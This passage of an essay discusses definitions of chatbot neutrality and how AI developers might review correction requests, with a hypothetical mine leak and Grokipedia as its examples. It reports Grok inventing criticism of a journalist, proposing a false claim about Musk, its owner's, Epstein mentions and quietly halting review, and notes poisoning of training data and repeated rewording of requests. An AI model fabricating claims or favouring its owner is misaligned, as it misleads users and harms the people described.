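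Three to five annotators scored each answer from 0 to 5, and an average of 3 or more counted as neutral. On the American drinking age, an answer complaining that the limit of 21 made no sense scored 0, while one explaining the medical argument for 21 and the legal argument for 18 scored 4.33.

The researchers then used a parameter-efficient form of reinforcement learning, which trains a small number of weights instead of the whole model. Training the whole model on so few examples can make it memorise them, and they saw signs of this in the methods that changed every weight. They compared this method with several other ways of training on the same data.

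| Share of answers that | Strongest alternative | Parameter-efficient reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Were neutral overall | 97.06% | 99.08% |
| Gave supporting details | 60.25% | 85.21% |
| Avoided oversimplifying | 68.74% | 91.43% |

The share of answers that were not neutral fell by about two-thirds, from 2.94 to 0.92 percent. The larger gains were in substance, which matters because a model can easily be neutral by saying almost nothing. The trained model did equally well on 30 topics outside the 89 in its training data, so it had apparently learned a way of writing and not just memorised positions on the training topics.

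But the researchers avoided the hardest problem, which is deciding what is controversial. They excluded topics on which scientists agree and kept ethical dilemmas on which large parts of the population disagree. They took these from lists that a debate website and a university library had already compiled. They acknowledge that they did not address where a model should get the perspectives it presents or how neutrality should be defined.

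Unlike Wikipedia's, their version of neutrality also does not rank scientific arguments above emotional or spiritual ones, because they wanted people to feel that an answer represented them. A peer-reviewed study and a widespread moral belief can have equal standing. This is defensible for a question about the drinking age, but an answer about the wells would give the laboratory's arsenic readings the same standing as local pride in the mine.

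### Maximum equal approval

Hoffmann and colleagues relied on trained annotators to judge neutrality. Jonathan Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes asking the people on each side of the dispute instead. His rule, maximum equal approval, defines the best answer to a controversial question as the one that the same percentage of people on each side call fair, with that percentage as high as possible. In the survey, people say whether the answer fairly represents their view among others, not whether they agree with it or would have written it that way.

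Stray rejects two simpler goals. A model trained never to change anybody's vote would have to hide good arguments from people who ought to hear them, and a model that made only true statements could still mislead by omission.

His rule works well on a question of values, such as whether the mine should be allowed to expand. In a hypothetical survey, equal numbers of the mine's supporters and opponents judge four possible answers.

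| Answer | Supporters who call it fair | Opponents who call it fair | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs at length, one line on the river | 85% | 25% | 25% |
| The river at length, one line on jobs | 20% | 88% | 20% |
| "People disagree", with no arguments | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Each side's best case in its own terms | 62% | 62% | 62% |

The fourth answer wins easily, but it could have lost a popular vote. If supporters made up 80 percent of the town, overall approval would be 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 25 = 73 percent for the answer about jobs and 62 percent for the balanced one. Stray's rule protects the opponents because it gives both sides equal standing whatever their numbers.

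A strict requirement of equal percentages can rule out a better draft. A draft that won over 70 percent of supporters and 65 percent of opponents would please more people on both sides than one that won over 62 percent of each, but it would be rejected for being unequal. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach at once. By that standard, the first draft is better because its lower figure, 65 percent, is above 62 percent.

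Nobody could survey the public about every question people ask a chatbot. Stray suggests training a second model to predict what each side would say and using its predictions to train the chatbot, much as developers already use reward models.

### Where it conflicts with due weight

Now suppose the new tests have convinced 19 of 20 hydrologists that the leak reached the wells, but many of the firm's supporters still refuse to believe it. A user then asks whether the leak reached the wells.

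| Answer | People who accept the finding and call the answer fair | People who reject the finding and call the answer fair | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, with the evidence and a sentence on the firm's denial | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Yes, with the evidence, the firm's best argument and the reasons hydrologists reject it | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Half the space for each explanation and no conclusion | 45% | 45% | 45% |

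Maximum equal approval selects the answer with no conclusion, which is the least informative of the three. If reliable sources divide as the hydrologists do, due weight would give the doubters roughly 10 words of a 200-word answer, while the selected answer gives them 100. Doubling the evidence for the leak would change the result only if it also changed what the doubters were willing to call fair.

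Stray presents his rule, maximum equal approval, as a way to quantify Wikipedia's neutrality policy, and quotes a passage about writing so that all the major participants agree that an article presents their views accurately. But the policy also requires due weight, which depends on a view's support in reliable sources, not on whether the people who hold it are satisfied. Maximum equal approval keeps the aim of writing text that opponents can accept, but doesn't weight views by their support in those sources. In this respect it is closer to Sanger's proposal of equal space.

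The two rules also treat small groups differently. Under due weight, a view that grows from 2 to 4 percent of the coverage in reliable sources gets slightly more space. Under Stray's rule, a group is either too small to count or counts as much as every other group, and he thinks surveys could handle perhaps three to five groups. An interested party therefore has a strong incentive to make its view look just popular enough to qualify. Stray acknowledges this weakness and says an adversary could exploit it by planting text in the training data.

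### What its defenders can answer

Defenders can reply that the invented figures assume people misread the question. The survey doesn't ask the firm's supporters whether the leak reached the wells. A supporter who thinks it didn't could honestly say that an answer states her argument well, even if the answer then explains why hydrologists reject it. If 70 percent of the doubters said this, the second answer would score 70 and beat the one with no conclusion. Stray also argues that people who care about accuracy will not approve of an answer that leaves out important evidence.

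This is a good reply, and researchers could test it by running such surveys on established facts. But Stray himself cites the hostile media effect, the tendency of people on both sides of a heated dispute to see even balanced reporting as biased against them. He thinks the best possible answer on whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might win only 20 percent approval from each side. People that suspicious are unlikely to approve of an answer that tells them they are wrong. They also have a reason to withhold approval if they know that withholding it will move the answer towards them. Bridging has the same problem.

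Defenders can also say that the rule was never meant for settled facts. Stray limits it to controversial questions, and thinks a chatbot that hedged about the shape of the Earth would be tiresome. He would still want it to include the best flat-Earth arguments if the user believed them, or if an important policy decision depended on the question, hoping that the arguments for a round Earth would prove more convincing. This need not be sycophantic, as long as the chatbot gives every user the same conclusion.

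However, the exemption does not cover the wells. Stray counts a position as significant if many people hold it or if it has consequences for many people, so a view held by 40 percent of the public qualifies. A developer could exempt the question because hydrologists agree, but would then be relying on expert sources to decide which views deserve equal treatment. That brings back due weight and the argument over which experts to trust.

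Stray's best argument is a moral one, which bases equal treatment on the equal dignity of the people who disagree, not on the equal merit of their views. This is a strong reason to describe the doubters' position in words they would recognise. But a model can respect people and still state a conclusion that the evidence supports, and the person drinking from the well needs that conclusion.

### What a model still lacks

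A developer could use equal approval for disputes about values and due weight for disputes about facts, which is roughly how OpenAI's Spec divides them. For facts, the Spec relies on "reliable sources", as Wikipedia does. But Wikipedia editors can also use its list of ratings and its noticeboard to determine what "reliable" means in a particular case. The definition that Ashkinaze and colleagues gave their models included neither.

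A developer could copy Wikipedia's list quickly, but would then have to defend disputed judgments that its staff had no part in making. The Anti-Defamation League, for example, could ask why a chatbot discounts it on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The list also covers mainly the sources that editors often discuss, so it may well omit the regional newspaper that reported the well tests.

Without such a list, the model's idea of reliability comes from its training text, its raters and its search engine, and perhaps no one has decided that the mix is right. OpenAI said in March 2026 that it does not want to train models to use the company's view of what is good for society to decide which instructions to obey, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That restraint makes sense for values, but a company that wants factual answers from reliable sources has to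 judge which sources are reliable.

Somebody also has to settle disagreements about those judgments. When Anthropic's two graders disagreed about Llama 4, its staff read the answers and worked out why. Staff could do the same for a disputed source, but the people affected would not see the discussion. The residents have no noticeboard where they can argue that a chatbot gives the regional newspaper too little weight, and they may never learn that the newspaper's standing was why the chatbot left out the wells.

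## How should a developer decide which corrections to accept?

A developer should judge each correction by the evidence for it, but the chatbot's accuracy and balance also depend on how many requests arrive and who sends them. Even careful reviewers approve some bad requests, so they make more bad changes when they receive more of them. If only one side complains, the chatbot can end up slanted even if reviewers judge every request correctly.

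### What a flood of requests does

Suppose a developer receives 1,000 requests to change a chatbot's answers, and 300 of them are right. Its reviewers accept 80 percent of the right requests and 10 percent of the wrong ones. They make 240 good changes and 70 bad ones, so more than three-quarters of the changes are good, and they leave 60 errors uncorrected.

Then some organised groups discover the complaints form, and the number of wrong requests rises from 700 to 7,000. The reviewers are as careful as before, so they still make 240 good changes, but they now make 700 bad ones. Only about a quarter of the changes are good. The ratio of good changes to bad ones is

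(right requests × share of them accepted) / (wrong requests × share of them accepted)

so ten times as many wrong requests cut it to a tenth. To get back to 70 bad changes, the reviewers would have to accept only 1 percent of wrong requests instead of 10.

This assumes the reviewers have time to read every request. If they can read only 1,000 of the 7,300 and choose them at random, they will see about 41 correct ones, and make about 33 good changes and 96 bad ones. A party that can't persuade the reviewers can therefore still submit so many requests that its opponents' are less likely to be read.

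This is the reason for limits on who may take part and how many requests each person may send. On its most disputed subjects, Wikipedia lets people change articles only after they have made 500 edits elsewhere on the site. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, lets almost anyone suggest an edit but restricts who may review it. According to *Automatic Prediction of Rejected Edits in Stack Overflow* (2022), reviewers need at least 2,000 reputation points.

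Suppose the developer requires a name and a supporting document with every request, and this stops 90 percent of the wrong requests but also 30 percent of the right ones. The reviewers now make only 70 bad changes instead of 700, but they also make fewer good ones, 168, so 132 errors remain instead of 60. The people who gave up are probably those with the fewest documents and the least time, such as the residents. Allowing only people harmed by an answer to complain would be worse, because it would exclude a hydrologist with no connection to the mine.

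A limit on the number of requests may restrict the most diligent helpers first. Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. The chatbot Grok writes the articles, and readers can only suggest changes. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found that 13 people had made 42.6 percent of all suggestions from humans, nearly 40,000 in total, while more than half of the contributors had made only one. An organisation can also get round a limit more easily than an individual can. If the developer allowed each person five requests a month, the mining firm could ask 50 employees to send five each.

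Grouping requests by claim would be fairer. If 6,000 letters ask the developer to delete the mention of the wells, the reviewers can consider the question once and give the same attention to a single letter from a resident on the other side. Everyone can still submit a request. However, a language model can now write 6,000 letters that all look different, so the developer needs a way to recognise that they make the same claim.

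Reviewers can also clear much of a queue quickly. *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026) describes a manual check of 690 rejected edits. More than half changed little of substance, about a fifth were really questions, comments or updates, and about a quarter introduced wrong or harmful content. A queue about contested facts would probably contain more harmful requests than one about code.

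### When only one side complains

Suppose a chatbot's answers about mining contain 200 errors, of which 100 hurt mining firms and 100 hurt people who live near mines. The firms pay staff to look for errors and report all 100 that hurt them, while the residents report none. The reviewers judge every report correctly and accept all 100 corrections. The answers now contain half as many errors, but every remaining error hurts the residents. The chatbot has become more accurate but also more slanted, even though each correction was right.

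Suppose instead that the firms report 90 of their errors and the residents 20 of theirs, and the reviewers accept 80 percent of these valid requests. That leaves 28 errors against the firms and 84 against the residents, a ratio of three to one. If the reviewers accepted every valid request, 10 errors against the firms and 80 against the residents would remain, a ratio of eight to one. Better review reduces errors but can make the imbalance worse.

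To restore the balance, the developer should look for errors that nobody has reported. Whenever it accepts a correction, its staff can check the chatbot's other statements on the subject against the same documents, especially statements that favour the party that complained. Rejecting some of the firms' valid corrections could also restore the balance, but the developer would then be keeping errors it knew about.

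The developer can also check a random sample. If the 100 remaining errors are spread among 10,000 statements, a sample of 500 would contain about five. If all five hurt the residents, the developer should suspect a slant, because if errors were equally likely to hurt either side, all five would hurt the same side only about one time in 16. The sample won't find the other 95 errors, but the developer can use it to decide where to search.

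An audit for errors against the silent side may find none. The residents may be silent because they have no time or have never seen the answers, but they may also be silent because the answers treat them fairly. A developer that expected equal numbers of errors on both sides would end up reporting errors that don't exist.

Complaints cluster on a few subjects. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, collected the 13,116 suggestions that 4,506 people made in Grokipedia's first four weeks. The suggestions covered about one page in 185. The pages that drew suggestions from the most people included those on Elon Musk and his companies, Adolf Hitler, Vladimir Putin, COVID-19 and climate change. An article on a copper mine would very likely have received no suggestions, though the site was new and the pattern may have changed since.

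### From a letter to a decision

In its letter, the mining firm asks for the right number of litres, half a sentence on the wells and the word "release". The developer should treat these as separate requests about fact, weighting and wording, so that being right about the litres doesn't help the firm with the other two. A page of the regulator's report can settle the number, but not the weighting or the wording.

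Senders should disclose who they are, who pays them and what they stand to gain, as Wikipedia asks of its editors. The developer's staff can then work out which documents a sender may be holding back, recognise 50 letters from one employer, and notice who has not written. The developer doesn't have to publish anyone's name. Some senders will lie about their interest, but they can still supply a genuine document, such as a copy of a regulator's report.

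An employee should then remove the letterhead and the pleas, and pass only the claim and the documents to the reviewer. The reviewer has to know who wrote each document, since the firm's pump logs deserve less trust than the regulator's report. But the regulator's report is equally reliable whoever submitted it.

Grok judged the same source inconsistently when asked to correct its entry on the journalist Charlie Savage. *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (Savage, 2026) explains that the entry contained criticism Grok had invented. It said that Savage had quoted selectively from an FBI lawyer's plea agreement in a July 2020 article, and that an article by another writer had accused him of this in early August. Neither article existed. A Wikipedia editor asked Grok to correct the entry and cited a blog post by Savage. Grok refused, partly because the request was vague and partly because the post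 came from the subject of the entry, who might be biased. The editor then limited her request to this accusation and added a Justice Department press release showing that the plea agreement dated from 19 August, after both supposed articles. Grok deleted the accusation and called the same blog post reliable because it came from the subject of the entry.

The second decision was right, but Savage was lucky that a date contradicted the story. Usually no document exists to prove that something never happened. When a chatbot has made a damaging claim without a source, the developer should have to find one or remove the claim. Wikipedia has a similar rule for challenged statements. The developer's rule should not extend to claims with good sources, or the firm could have the mention of arsenic removed simply by denying it.

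The people who decide whether to accept a correction about the mine should have no stake in the outcome. That excludes an employee with a house by the river, the sales team if the mining firm is a customer, and whoever approved the original answer.

If the reviewers accept a correction, the developer should fix that error without giving the sender the kind of wider influence that Starbuck gained in his settlement with Meta. A person harmed by an answer may deserve an apology or money, but neither gives them influence over other answers.

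While the staff have the regulator's report open, they should check the rest of the answer against it. Suppose page 112 shows that the river met the legal standard within six weeks at two measuring stations but took five months at a third. The answer's error favours the firm, and none of the residents had noticed it.

The developer should then publish its decisions in a log. For the mine, it might look like this:

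| Request | Sender | Decision and reason | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change 900,000 litres to 90,000 | The firm | Accepted; regulator's final report | Each new model |
| Add the well tests and the firm's reply | Residents | Accepted; three of twelve reliable sources cover both | Each new model |
| Cut the wells to half a sentence | The firm | Rejected; too short to give both explanations | In a year |
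| Put the arsenic first and at length | Residents | Rejected; nine of twelve sources do not discuss it | In a year, or when new tests appear |
| Use "release" or "disaster" | Both | Neither; "leak" describes the event without judging it | On appeal |
| Correct the river's recovery time | Nobody (found in the audit) | Corrected; regulator's report, page 112 | Each new model |

This lets the residents see what the firm asked for and lets researchers check the reasons. Researchers could also count how often each side wins, although a side may win more often because it sends better requests. An entry about a private person, such as Holmen, should not repeat the false accusation.

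Anyone who reads the log should be able to appeal to a different reviewer, but the developer should hear an appeal only if it contains new evidence or identifies a specific mistake in the reasoning. In the original example, the reviewers wrongly rejected 60 requests and rightly rejected 630. If the senders appealed every rejection, and the second reviewers were as accurate as the first, the appeals would produce 48 more good changes and 63 more bad ones.

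Each decision also needs a review date. New tests could change the best answer about the arsenic, and the old figure for the litres could reappear when the developer trains its next model.

### Who should do the reviewing

The developer's staff can open the regulator's report and correct a number the same day, so they should handle plain errors. However, they work for a company that wants to avoid lawsuits and please its customers, and few of them know anything about groundwater. They could learn from professional editors. *Editorial Alignment* (2026) describes two workshops in which four encyclopedia editors helped design a standard for a chatbot that answers from their articles. The editors were most concerned about the reliability of those articles, some of which were out of date or contradicted others.

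An outside panel could include experts, such as a hydrologist, and would have less reason to protect the developer. It would be the best choice for disputes about weighting or about which sources are reliable. But whoever appoints the members can control the panel, as a clique took control of the administrator posts on Croatian Wikipedia, so several bodies with different interests should share the appointments. Panels are also slow, so the developer should save them for disputes that many people ask about.

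The firm would find it hard to pack a jury of users chosen at random. If 50 of its employees are among 100,000 eligible users, a jury of 12 will include at least one of them less than 1 percent of the time, whereas all 50 could turn up for an open vote. Juries suit disputes over wording, and the developer could ask for agreement across opposing camps, as in bridging. But random selection doesn't ensure that jurors have the expertise to judge the arsenic question.

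A model can read a 200-page report in seconds, so it could review the entire queue, but people can keep rewording a bad request until the model accepts it. If a model accepts 10 percent of bad requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten versions has a 65 percent chance of getting one accepted. Real attempts are not independent, but a persistent sender also learns from each refusal, as Savage did in a good cause. A model may also share the error it is asked to correct, if it learned the extra zero from the same news story. It is safer to have a model group requests, find the relevant page and point out weak evidence, and to leave the decision to people.

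### Grokipedia's model as a reviewer

xAI gave the decision to the model. A reader of Grokipedia highlights a passage, proposes a change and cites sources, and Grok accepts or rejects the suggestion with an explanation. In the first few months, half of all suggestions got a decision within about three minutes. On Wikipedia, a request from someone with a conflict of interest can wait for weeks.

According to DiResta and Robertson, Grok approved 76.5 percent of factual edits before late April 2026. This rate doesn't establish that Grok reviewed them well. If it approved 80 percent of correct edits and 10 percent of incorrect ones, about 95 percent of the edits must have been correct. But if only 70 percent were correct and Grok approved 90 percent of those, it must also have approved 45 percent of the incorrect ones. To find out how well Grok reviewed the edits, researchers would have to check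 a sample of approved and rejected ones against the facts.

DiResta and Robertson point out that 97 percent of the submissions were labeled as factual updates, and conclude that junk had not overwhelmed the system. The label is weak evidence because a false claim can carry it too. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, whose data they also used, had found spam, vandalism and politically biased edits in the log alongside genuine corrections.

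Grok also reviews its own suggestions. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), an account of the Tow Center's analysis, reports that Grok had come to make more than three-quarters of all suggestions. It accepted two-thirds of its own and 70 percent of those from people. A model can easily miss the same error twice, even if it rejects a third of its own suggestions. On 31 January 2026, Grok suggested adding to the article on Musk, who controls xAI, that the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned Musk. A batch released the day before had mentioned him several times.

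Grok stopped reviewing suggestions around 24 April, and xAI did not announce it. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting, including an uncontroversial one that SpaceX had gone public in June. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported on 30 September that Grok had begun to process suggestions again. For about five months, nobody with a false biography could get it corrected through suggestions.

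The public record of decisions was unreliable too. In November 2025, PolitiFact found that readers could not see which edits had changed an article. Grokipedia later listed the suggestions for each article and their outcomes, but a mass rewrite of the site in March 2026 apparently broke the links between the suggestions and the text. Many accepted edits then appeared as rejected, even though some of the changes were still in the articles. This happened to nine of ten early edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales. A developer should log each change as a new entry and never overwrite an old one.

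Grokipedia's articles contain many errors. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) counted 32 in his own biography, which was labeled "fact-checked by Grok". A second article confused him with a baseball player of the same name. *LLMpedia* (2026) also describes articles that blend several people into one. It rated 79.1 percent of the Grokipedia claims it covered as true and 1.8 percent as false, leaving about 19 percent in neither group.

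Adair's much shorter Wikipedia biography had no errors, but he thought it dwelt on trivial events and lacked any criticism of his work. He had not tried to improve it because he understood that Wikipedia's conflict-of-interest policy prohibits people from editing their own biographies, though he could have proposed changes on the talk page. If such a rule deters the founder of a fact-checking organisation, it will deter many other people, so developers should state plainly on their complaints forms that interested parties are welcome to use them.

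Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, found that much of Grokipedia's content closely followed Wikipedia's but that its citations differed greatly. According to Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites*, the heavily rewritten entries were often about sensitive subjects. DiResta, in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, reports that 85.3 percent of Grokipedia's controversial articles cited sources that Wikipedia's editors rate as generally unreliable, compared with 53 percent of Wikipedia's.

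That comparison uses Wikipedia's own ratings as its baseline, and longer articles have more room for a bad source. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) notes that earlier studies examined Grokipedia's first version, which was much wordier than the next. But *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) sorts sources by type instead of by Wikipedia's rating, and includes a September 2026 check of 200 articles on core topics. In 88 percent of them, academic work made up a smaller share of Grokipedia's citations than of Wikipedia's.

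A reviewer who considers one edit at a time can also miss a slant that runs through thousands of articles. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) used a program that estimates whether a sentence's author supports conservatives or liberals. On both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, politicians who voted more conservatively in Congress had biographies whose authors seemed more conservative, but the effect was about twice as strong on Grokipedia. Compared with Wikipedia, Grokipedia's biographies of the most liberal politicians were further to the left and those of the most conservative were further to the right, with a smaller overall shift to the right.

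For example, Wikipedia reports that Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed a law against abortion, and Grokipedia adds that he was a "longstanding pro-life advocate", which may well be true. Koch and Posztos acknowledge that their program cannot distinguish between describing a politician's position and sharing it, so part of the difference may come from fuller description. They found no extra favour towards the 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political committee had spent at least $100,000. That is reassuring about whether an owner might use an encyclopedia to favour politicians in races he spent money on, but the test did not cover articles about Musk himself.

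### What a developer can't copy from Wikipedia

Wikipedia's methods depend partly on conditions that a chatbot's developer lacks, such as a public history of every article. A developer can publish its decisions, but a list of changed weights would mean nothing to a reader. It could instead publish tests of how often the chatbot gives a wrong answer before and after a correction. Such tests can't rule out every error. If the developer asks about the spill in 200 different ways and never gets the old figure, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.5 percent.

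A chatbot's users also have no shared page to argue about. For heavily disputed subjects, a developer could publish the chatbot's usual answers to a standard set of questions and invite objections. Answers in private conversations would still vary, but people would have a common text to criticise.

A mistaken change at an AI company can reach every user, and only the company can reverse it, whereas many people can undo a bad decision on Wikipedia without asking permission. The company's reviewers therefore have to be more careful than a Wikipedia editor who fixes a sentence in passing.

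People who lose an argument on Wikipedia can leave and start their own version, because its licence lets anyone copy the encyclopedia. This gives editors some reason to treat dissenters well. Musk used the licence to create Grokipedia, for which Grok copied hundreds of thousands of articles. This may even have helped Wikipedia. *To wiki, perchance to groki* (Bayer and Mitchsavl, 2026) describes a study by two economists, who compared Wikipedia biographies that had a Grokipedia version with similar ones that did not. In the three weeks after Grokipedia's launch, having a rival version led to more editing on Wikipedia, though publicity around the launch may explain much of this. An unhappy chatbot user can switch to a competitor, but can't copy the model and correct it unless the developer has released the weights.

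### Cost, gaming and the developer's own interest

Careful review is expensive. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 requests concern plain errors and take 20 minutes each, and the other 200 concern weighting or wording and take 10 hours each. That comes to about 2,270 hours, or a little more than a year's work for one person. At 100,000 requests a year, the developer would need about 125 full-time reviewers. A large company can afford that, but a small one would have to start with the errors that do the most harm or reach the most people. Several small developers could share a review panel, since their chatbots will often get the same facts wrong.

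The firm can also learn from published rules what evidence to produce, but if it responds by handing over genuine pump logs, the rule has worked. Keeping the rules secret would mainly hurt the residents, who lack the resources to learn them by trial and error. Grokipedia's criteria for accepting suggestions were opaque to users, as *Grokipedia falls flat but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia* (2025) points out, and Savage had to work out what would persuade Grok. A developer should publish its standards of evidence, but not which answers it will audit or how it recognises coordinated letters.

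The procedure is weakest when the developer is itself an interested party, for example when people ask about its owner, its safety record, its competitors or a law it opposes. Its staff should not decide those cases. It could send them to the outside panel, publish the panel's decisions and explain in writing any it does not follow. Nothing would stop it from ignoring the panel or ending its funding, but a public log would make this harder to hide. xAI never announced that Grok had stopped reviewing suggestions, and DiResta and Robertson found out because they could see the queue.
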